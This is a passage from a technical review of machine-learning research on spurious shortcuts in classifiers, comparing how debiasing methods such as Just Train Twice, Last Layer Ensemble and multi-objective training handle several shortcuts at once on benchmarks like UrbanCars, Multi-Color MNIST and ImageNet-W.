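| Only object misleads | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Both mislead | −3.69 | −0.75 |

Once the model ignores the background, it misclassifies the images where only the object misleads, even though the object's contribution is unchanged at 2.94. It still misclassifies the images where both the object and the background mislead, but by a smaller margin.

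In this model, Alavi proves that removing another shortcut can lower accuracy for some groups but never for the worst group. Removing every shortcut may be unnecessary. If the car's appearance predicted the label correctly 97% of the time, it would contribute 3.48, and ignoring only the background would make all four totals positive.

Alavi found the same pattern in photographs by adding a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Training on images with randomly replaced backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark as well raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The losses can be much larger with more shortcuts. In a version of the cat and dog images with eight shortcuts, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on groups where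 only the other four were misleading.

The published UrbanCars figures can show how much the object matters on both kinds of background. In-distribution accuracy is a weighted average of four accuracies. Three follow from the gaps, so the fourth, for images where both shortcuts match, can be calculated. It is 99.2% for ERM. The next table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the object changes from matching to misleading.

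| Method | Loss when background matches | Loss when background misleads | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.8 | 53.9 | 33.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 20.2 | 51.6 | 35.9 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | 14.5 | 32.0 | 23.3 |
| EIIL, 1 epoch | 26.3 | 40.7 | 33.5 |

A misleading object lowers accuracy more for EIIL, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice than for ERM when the background matches, which the object gap reflects, but less when the background also misleads. Averaged over both cases, the loss for EIIL is about the same as for ERM, while the loss for Learning from Failure is slightly larger and the loss for Just Train Twice is considerably smaller.

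Alavi's rerun of UrbanCars tested reliance on the object more directly by replacing the object in each image with another one. This changed 18.0% of ERM's predictions but only 13.7% of those by Just Train Twice. The object gap was nevertheless larger for Just Train Twice than for ERM (16.4 points versus 10.1), while the background gap was smaller (1.2 versus 8.3). When both shortcuts were misleading, Just Train Twice reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for ERM.

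The rerun thus reproduced the trade-off for Just Train Twice, though the method's object gap varied considerably across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. It did not reproduce the trade-off for EIIL. EIIL's object gap was the same as ERM's, and its background gap was only 1.1 points smaller. Alavi used different training settings from Li and colleagues and reported EIIL after its last epoch, whereas Li and colleagues chose the epoch using group labels.

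Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the images the classifier will be used on. If they resemble the training data, images where only the object is misleading are 19 times as common as images where both shortcuts are, and ERM is more accurate overall than Just Train Twice. If all four kinds of image are equally common, the accuracies above average 74.1% for ERM and 80.8% for Just Train Twice with a one-epoch first model.

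### Digits with two colours

The clearest case of one shortcut replacing another comes from Multi-Color MNIST, a dataset Li and colleagues created for the DebiAN paper. Each image shows a handwritten digit on a background with one colour on the left and another on the right. In the training set, the left colour is the one paired with that digit in 99% of images, and the colour on the right is the one paired with it in 95%.

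| Left colour | Right colour | ERM | Learning from Failure | EIIL | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Matches | Misleads | 97.1% | 4.7% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Misleads | Matches | 27.5% | 98.6% | 70.8% | 76.5% |
| Misleads | Misleads | 5.2% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 16.0% |
| Average | | 57.4% | 52.0% | 69.7% | 72.0% |

ERM relies mainly on the left colour, while Learning from Failure relies almost exclusively on the right one. The first model in Learning from Failure was 100% accurate at identifying images with a misleading left colour, but no better than chance at identifying those with a misleading right colour. The second model therefore learned to ignore the left colour and use the right one, and had lower average accuracy than ERM.

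EIIL and DebiAN avoided this trade-off. Both greatly improved accuracy where the left colour misleads and lost at most 1.5 points where the right one does. However, neither learned to recognise the digits reliably without help from a colour. When both colours mislead, EIIL's accuracy was 10.9% and DebiAN's was 16.0%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

In a less artificial test, Li and colleagues trained networks to classify gender in CelebA, where lipstick and heavy makeup can serve as shortcuts. DebiAN improved on ordinary training for both shortcuts, raising worst-group accuracy for lipstick from 53.9% to 61.7%. But lipstick and heavy makeup often occur together, so a method that finds one can also reduce reliance on the other.

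### Seven weaker shortcuts

With many weaker shortcuts, Learning from Failure can do much better. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, introduced Biased MNIST, where each image is a grid of nine cells and one cell contains the digit to classify. Seven other properties are shortcuts:

- the colour of the digit and its position in the grid
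- the background colour
- the type and colour of a texture
- the shapes in the other cells and their colour

Each property has ten possible values, and in 70% of the training images it takes the value associated with the digit. In the test set, the properties are unrelated to the digit.

Learning from Failure reached 56.6% accuracy, compared with 42.0% for ordinary training. Methods that used shortcut labels did worse than ordinary training, with 30.1% for upweighting rare groups and 27.2% for group DRO. One likely reason is that the number of groups grows tenfold with each labelled shortcut. Seven shortcuts have ten million combinations of values, so nearly all of them must be absent from the training data.

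Biased MNIST also has far more training images in which a shortcut conflicts with the label than UrbanCars does. If its seven shortcuts are independent within each class, all of them match the digit in only 8.2% of the training images, and about two are misleading in an average image. A first model that follows several shortcuts will make errors on images where different combinations of them mislead, so its errors need not identify one shortcut. The average accuracy does not show whether Learning from Failure amplified reliance on any of the seven.

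Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested do not scale to multiple forms of bias. Even the best one misclassified 43% of the digits. The gain from Learning from Failure did not carry over to their other datasets. On CelebA, its accuracy was 77.8%, below the 80.3% of ordinary training. On a set of questions about photographs, where nobody can list all the shortcuts, the two were nearly equal, at 45.1% and 44.8%.

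### Watermark, texture and background on ImageNet

Li and colleagues also looked at shortcuts that occur naturally in ImageNet, to see whether reducing reliance on one increases reliance on another. They discovered one of these shortcuts, a watermark in Chinese characters that runs across the middle of many training photographs of cartons but none of the validation photographs of cartons. To test whether networks rely on it, they created ImageNet-W by adding a similar transparent watermark to every validation image.

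The watermark lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. The model's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points because it labelled many more images as cartons. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models tested. Even CLIP models that had never been trained on ImageNet became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons. Li and colleagues found watermarked carton photographs in LAION, a web collection used to train some of these models.

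The comparison of debiasing methods retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. It measured reliance on texture by the drop in accuracy on images repainted in other styles, and reliance on the background by the drop when the background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. The drops and the carton gain are in percentage points.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Drop with watermark | Carton gain with watermark | Drop with changed texture | Drop with changed background |
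|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 76.4% | 26.2 | 36 | 69.3 | 5.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.3% | 26.4 | 32 | 69.5 | 5.6 |
| EIIL | 71.6% | 33.5 | 24 | 66.0 | 6.4 |
| DebiAN | 76.3% | 26.4 | 36 | 69.4 | 5.5 |

Apart from EIIL, the methods change each drop by at most one point and do not noticeably reduce reliance on any of the three shortcuts. The carton gains are larger, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference between 30 and 36 points amounts to three images.

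EIIL loses less accuracy than ERM when images are repainted to change their texture, but only because it starts from a lower accuracy on the original images. Its accuracy on the repainted images is 5.5%, compared with 7.0% for ERM. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that EIIL relies less on texture, although it seems to rely more on the watermark and background.

The changes were larger when Li and colleagues trained the whole network. Learning from Failure reduced the watermark drop from 26.6 to 17.6 points, but it increased the background drop from 5.5 to 8.1 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 70.3%. Just Train Twice reduced the watermark drop to 15.7 points, increased the background drop to 6.8 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only half a point.

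## Attempts to handle several shortcuts at once

Methods for handling several shortcuts at once differ most in the information they require in advance. Some need a list of the shortcuts, and others need labels for every shortcut on every training example. A few need only class labels but make assumptions about how a network represents shortcuts.

### Last Layer Ensemble: a list of shortcuts

Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The method needs a list of the shortcuts, but no labels marking the training images on which they mislead. Each shortcut requires an augmentation, a way of altering training images so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For UrbanCars, one augmentation swaps backgrounds between urban and country cars, and another swaps the objects beside them. For ImageNet, the augmentations add watermarks, repaint images in other styles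 and replace backgrounds.

Augmentations can interfere with each other. Repainting an image, for example, can make its watermark stand out more. Last Layer Ensemble therefore keeps them apart:

1. A shared network computes features for all images, original and altered.
2. Each augmentation has its own last layer, which trains only on images altered in that way. One more last layer trains on the originals.
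3. A further classifier, the shift predictor, learns which augmentation produced an image. Its gradient does not reach the shared network, because that would teach the network to represent the shortcuts.
4. For a new image, the method averages the last layers' scores, weighted by the shift predictor's probabilities.

On UrbanCars, the method's in-distribution accuracy was 96.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the background was misleading, by 2.7 when the object was, and by 5.9, to 90.8%, when both were. The corresponding drops for ERM were 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points. An earlier augmentation method, CF+F, eliminated the drop for misleading objects but still lost 16.0 points when the background was misleading.

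The ImageNet results show the effect of each augmentation alone. All the models are ResNet-50s with only the last layer retrained. The drops and the carton gain are in percentage points.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Drop with watermark | Carton gain with watermark | Drop on repainted images | Drop on ImageNet-R | Drop with changed background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
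| Watermark augmentation | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Texture augmentation | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 5.7 |
| Background augmentation | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

Last Layer Ensemble improves on ERM in every test, but it improves most when the test images are altered in the same way as the augmented training images. ImageNet-R also tests reliance on texture, but it uses artistic and other renditions of objects instead of automatically repainted photographs. On ImageNet-R, Last Layer Ensemble reduces the accuracy drop by only 1.3 points compared with ERM, less than texture augmentation alone does.

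The method needs the shift predictor to handle the watermark. When Li and colleagues averaged the last layers equally instead, the watermark drop rose to 17.8 points. The method's main limitation is that it needs a list of shortcuts in advance, and nobody could have listed the watermark before Li and colleagues discovered it.

### Multi-objective training: labels for every shortcut

In *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) use labels for all the shortcuts. They group training examples by which shortcuts match the class label, so $D$ shortcuts give $2^D$ groups. Each group contains examples of every class.

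Relying more on a shortcut lowers the loss in groups where it matches and raises the loss where it misleads. The groups' gradients then point in conflicting directions. Learning the intended feature lowers the loss in every group. The method trains the network on a weighted sum of the group losses, and every ten steps it adjusts the weights $q_g$ to reduce

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) + \lambda \Big\lVert \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta) \Big\rVert^2.$$

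The second term favours weights that cancel the conflicting parts of the gradients, leaving the direction that helps all groups. It reaches zero only when no small change to the network would improve every group at once.

Kim and colleagues test this on MultiCelebA, a selection of CelebA faces. The task is to recognise high cheekbones, and the shortcuts are gender and age.

| Method | Shortcut labels | In-distribution | Only age misleads | Only gender misleads | Both mislead |
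|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 97.0% | 89.2% | 58.2% | 19.0% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 81.9% | 71.7% | 80.2% | 71.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 78.7% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 51.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 83.5% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Upweighting rare groups | Yes | 83.4% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 78.7% |
| Multi-objective training | Yes | 84.3% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% |

Learning from Failure does surprisingly well without shortcut labels when both shortcuts mislead, but it still amplifies the weaker shortcut, age. When only age misleads, its accuracy drops 10.2 points from the in-distribution level, compared with 7.8 points for ERM and 17.9 for Just Train Twice.

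Multi-objective training does best when both shortcuts are misleading, though much of its advantage over ERM comes from balancing the groups. Average accuracy over the four groups is 63.8% for ERM, 79.2% with equal group weights and 82.9% with adjusted weights. Kim and colleagues also tested the model with a third shortcut that was not labeled in training. When all three shortcuts were misleading, its accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 11.1% for ERM.

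On UrbanCars, multi-objective training correctly classifies 87.6% of the images where both shortcuts mislead. Last Layer Ensemble classifies more of them correctly and doesn't use shortcut labels for the training images, but it needs an augmentation for each shortcut.

Even with labels for both shortcuts, multi-objective training reaches only 48.1% accuracy on Multi-Color MNIST when both colours are misleading. De Moura Matos and colleagues also use advance knowledge of the shortcuts on this dataset, training a separate auxiliary classifier for each colour.

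In the same experiments, Kim and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 74.2% for ERM, compared with 57.4% in the DebiAN paper. Their ERM figure is also higher than the DebiAN paper's results for EIIL (69.7%) and DebiAN itself (72.0%), so the apparent benefit of both methods may come from a weak baseline.

### Partition-and-Debias: experts at several depths

Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) proposed *Partition-and-Debias*, which needs only class labels. They based it on the hypothesis that different shortcuts are easiest to detect at different depths of a network. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on a later version of Biased MNIST, where each of seven shortcuts matches the digit 95% of the time. They then froze the network and, after each of its four blocks, fitted a classifier for each property. Texture was easiest to identify after the first block, position and size after the last,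 and most other properties after the third.

Their method trains two networks, one with the GCE loss to capture shortcuts and one with example weights like those in Learning from Failure. After each block, a small module called an expert makes a prediction from both networks' features. A penalty encourages neighbouring experts to detect different shortcuts. Later in training, the method swaps shortcut features between images. A gating module then sets how much each expert contributes to the final prediction.

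With all seven shortcuts, Partition-and-Debias reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, 46.5% for DebiAN and 35.2% for Learning from Failure. Partition-and-Debias had no advantage over the ordinary network on photographs of faces where two shortcuts, gender and glasses, were correlated with age. Both scored 74.3% when the correlation was 95%. When it was 99%, Partition-and-Debias scored 66.6% and the ordinary network 67.0%.

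The ablations suggest that inferring shortcuts contributes little, even when there are seven. Four experts at different depths reached 67.5% without example weights or any other debiasing, while placing all the experts after the last block gave 52.1%. Most of the gain therefore comes from using features at several depths. Partition-and-Debias also needs some bias-conflicting training images and has more parameters than a single network.

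### Does a second round find the second shortcut?

Another option is to repeat the inference with a new first model that relies on whatever shortcut remains. Suppose the first round on UrbanCars balances the background by giving a weight of 19 to every image where the background is misleading. A new first model trained on the weighted data should then rely on the object, so its errors identify the images where the object is misleading. The result depends on whether the second round keeps the weights from the first.

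| Weights for the second model | Background matches car | Object matches car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| First round only | 50% | 95% |
| Second round replaces the first | 95% | 50% |
| Second round multiplies the first | 50% | 50% |

Replacing the old weights with the new ones brings back the background shortcut. Multiplying the two sets of weights balances both shortcuts, but the largest weight is then 361. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, the 4,000 images in each class then provide only as much information as about 144 equally weighted images.

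A weight that is too large can also bring back the first shortcut. With a weight of 100, the value Just Train Twice uses on Waterbirds, the background would match the car in only 16% of the weighted data. A new first model could learn to predict the class that does not match the background. Its errors would be images with matching backgrounds, and upweighting those would restore the original correlation.

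No method in the UrbanCars experiments multiplies weights across rounds. The closest comparison is Just Train Twice with a two-epoch first model, whose error set replaces the one-epoch set instead of adding to it. The object gap narrowed and the background gap widened, as expected from the third row of the table. DebiAN keeps updating its groups during training but does not accumulate weights, and all its gaps stayed within one point of ERM's.

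### Language models that name the shortcuts

A language model can propose possible shortcuts when no list of them is available. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested PRISM, PRISM-mini and RoboShot, which take this approach, on CLIP's frozen image features. These methods prompt a language model for attributes that might be misleading, then use CLIP's text features to suppress those attributes in the image features.

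On UrbanCars, an ordinary linear classifier fitted to the unaltered features had a worst-group accuracy of 38.71%. When the same type of classifier was fitted to the altered features, this accuracy fell to 3.23% for PRISM, 8.06% for RoboShot and 11.29% for PRISM-mini. One reason is that language models have learned common associations, such as trucks on country roads, but the objects in UrbanCars were added artificially.

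Mertia and colleagues then gave PRISM and PRISM-mini the two true shortcuts. Accuracy rose to 17.74% for PRISM and 20.97% for PRISM-mini, still well below that of the unaltered features. They point out that CLIP's text directions for the background and the object overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other. This overlap alone would not prevent a method from removing both. The altered features probably also lose information about the cars, since PRISM's overall accuracy with the true shortcuts was 67.94%, compared with 81.18% for the unaltered features.

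Naming the shortcuts sometimes works. FairerCLIP, which relies on a person to name them, reached 58.06% when it classified images by their similarity to text descriptions, but only 8.06% with a linear classifier. BiasEdit, the image-editing method of Seo and colleagues, finds attributes with a vision-language model. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and both gender and age as shortcuts, its worst-group accuracy was 63.41%, compared with 46.90% for ERM and 51.08% for Learning from Failure. Its in-distribution accuracy was 96.53%, while that of Learning from Failure fell to 62.15%. Gender and age are much more familiar associations than the objects in UrbanCars.

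### Separating similar images from different classes

Mertia and colleagues instead propose looking for pairs of images from different classes that have unusually similar CLIP features, so no shortcut has to be named. In UrbanCars, two images with the same type of car and background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowers it to 0.589, and changing only the type of car lowers it to 0.584. An urban and a country car can therefore have very similar features if their surroundings match.

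| What the two images share | All pairs from different classes | Most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| Background only | 8.6% | 35.2% |
| Object only | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Both shortcuts | 0.9% | 47.6% |

Of the 986 pairs above the similarity threshold, 94.8% share at least one shortcut. Similarity can reveal both shortcuts at once because sharing either one raises it, and sharing both raises it most. A first model's errors, however, mainly reflect the shortcut that dominates its predictions at the time.

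Each pair that shares a shortcut includes a bias-conflicting image. If an urban car and a country car both have a country background, the urban car is the bias-conflicting one because its background is misleading. This is true only if the usual shortcut value differs between the classes. If two classes usually had the same background, their most similar pairs could consist entirely of bias-aligned images.

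The method learns one linear transformation of the features that pushes the similar pairs apart and pulls dissimilar images of the same class together. To separate two images that differ only in the car, the transformation must reduce the influence of what they share. Mertia and colleagues then fit an ordinary linear classifier to the transformed features.

In the results table, the method's worst-group accuracy is 81.18%, averaged over three runs, both with the linear classifier and when comparing images with text descriptions. Its overall accuracy with the linear classifier is 90.59%. The worst-group figure is easy to misread because the paper's main results also list 81.18% as the overall accuracy of the unaltered features, while the supplement lists that accuracy as 83.87%.

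Accuracy also rose from 68.55% to 85.22% on the worst group defined by background alone, and from 65.32% to 83.60% on the worst group defined by object alone. Because these groups mix images where one shortcut misleads with images where both do, accuracy could still have fallen on images where only one misleads, which is where amplification would appear.

The benefit depends strongly on the encoder. In single runs, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.71% to 83.87% with CLIP, but only from 80.65% to 83.87% with DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone. The reported percentages imply that the worst group has 62 images, so the DINOv3 improvement comes from two more correctly classified images. Switching from CLIP to DINOv3 without debiasing improves worst-group accuracy almost as much as debiasing CLIP.

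### One model, five definitions of speaker group

CHORD, which combines evidence from several encoders, might also reduce reliance on several shortcuts at once. Li and colleagues tested this on CREMA-D, a dataset of emotional speech recordings. They trained one model without speaker attributes, then measured its worst-group accuracy under five definitions of the groups.

| Groups defined by emotion and | ERM | CHORD |
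|---|---|---|
| Sex | 62.00% | 66.70% |
| Race (two categories) | 61.54% | 69.62% |
| Age (two categories) | 62.50% | 69.41% |
| Age (four categories) | 52.63% | 64.52% |
| Sex and race combined | 59.46% | 64.86% |
| Mean | 59.63% | 67.02% |

Worst-group accuracy improved under every definition, while average accuracy stayed at 77.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the model is more robust under several possible group definitions, but they do not conclude that CHORD recovered each shortcut separately. The five definitions overlap because they use only three attributes. The test does not show that any of these attributes is a shortcut, so it is weaker evidence than the test on UrbanCars, where the correlations are known.

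### Invariant risk minimisation in text

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) could in principle reject several shortcuts at once if each one's relation to the label varies between environments. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on diverse shortcuts in text, but only one at a time. They ran nine experiments, pairing each of three ways a shortcut can arise with each of three datasets. All nine used fixed features from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

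In one experiment, the word "moon" or "sun" was inserted throughout book reviews. The label recorded whether readers found the review helpful, and the word matched it 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. At test time the word always pointed to the wrong label. ERM reached 11.7% accuracy and IRM 67.2%. Across the nine experiments, IRM improved accuracy on such reversed data by 6.9 to 58.1 points and lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

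These results do not automatically extend to several shortcuts at once. Suppose the classes are balanced, and one shortcut matches the label 70% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, while another does the reverse. If the two are independent within each class, then when they agree, they match the label 95.5% of the time in both environments. When they disagree, a classifier that weights them equally gives each class a probability of 50%, which is accurate in both environments because the classes are equally common among those examples. This classifier satisfies IRM's constraint exactly while using only the shortcuts. More environments could expose this, but someone would have to construct or find them.

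Grunenwald and colleagues built their environments from known shortcuts and left comparisons with Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice to future work. They found that a single penalty can affect classes differently. In film reviews where an actor's name was the shortcut, a strong penalty left the model sensitive to misleading names in negative reviews but reversed their effect in positive ones.

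### Assumptions, cost and evidence

| Method | What it needs besides class labels | Main cost | Evidence on several shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Layer Ensemble | A complete list and an augmentation for each shortcut | Altered images and extra last layers | All three UrbanCars gaps below 6 points; improvements on three ImageNet shortcuts |
| Multi-objective training | Labels for every shortcut | Annotation; twice as many groups with each added shortcut | 82.6% on MultiCelebA and 87.6% on UrbanCars when both mislead |
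| Partition-and-Debias | Shortcuts that are detectable at different depths | Two networks and four experts | Large gain with seven artificial shortcuts, none with two |
| Separating similar pairs | An encoder that places images with shared shortcuts close together | One linear transformation; four settings to tune | 81.2% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
| CHORD | Several pretrained encoders | About 14 seconds on CelebA, after computing the features | Gains under five overlapping group definitions |
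| IRM | Environments that expose every shortcut | Finding the environments; lower in-distribution accuracy | Separate tests only |

The UrbanCars figures can't be used to rank the methods because the models and metrics differ. Last Layer Ensemble and multi-objective training use a ResNet-50, and their accuracies are averaged over the two classes. Mertia and colleagues use CLIP features and report accuracy on the worse class. Li and colleagues also used validation labels for both shortcuts to decide when to stop training Last Layer Ensemble, so even its UrbanCars result depends on more than a list of shortcuts.
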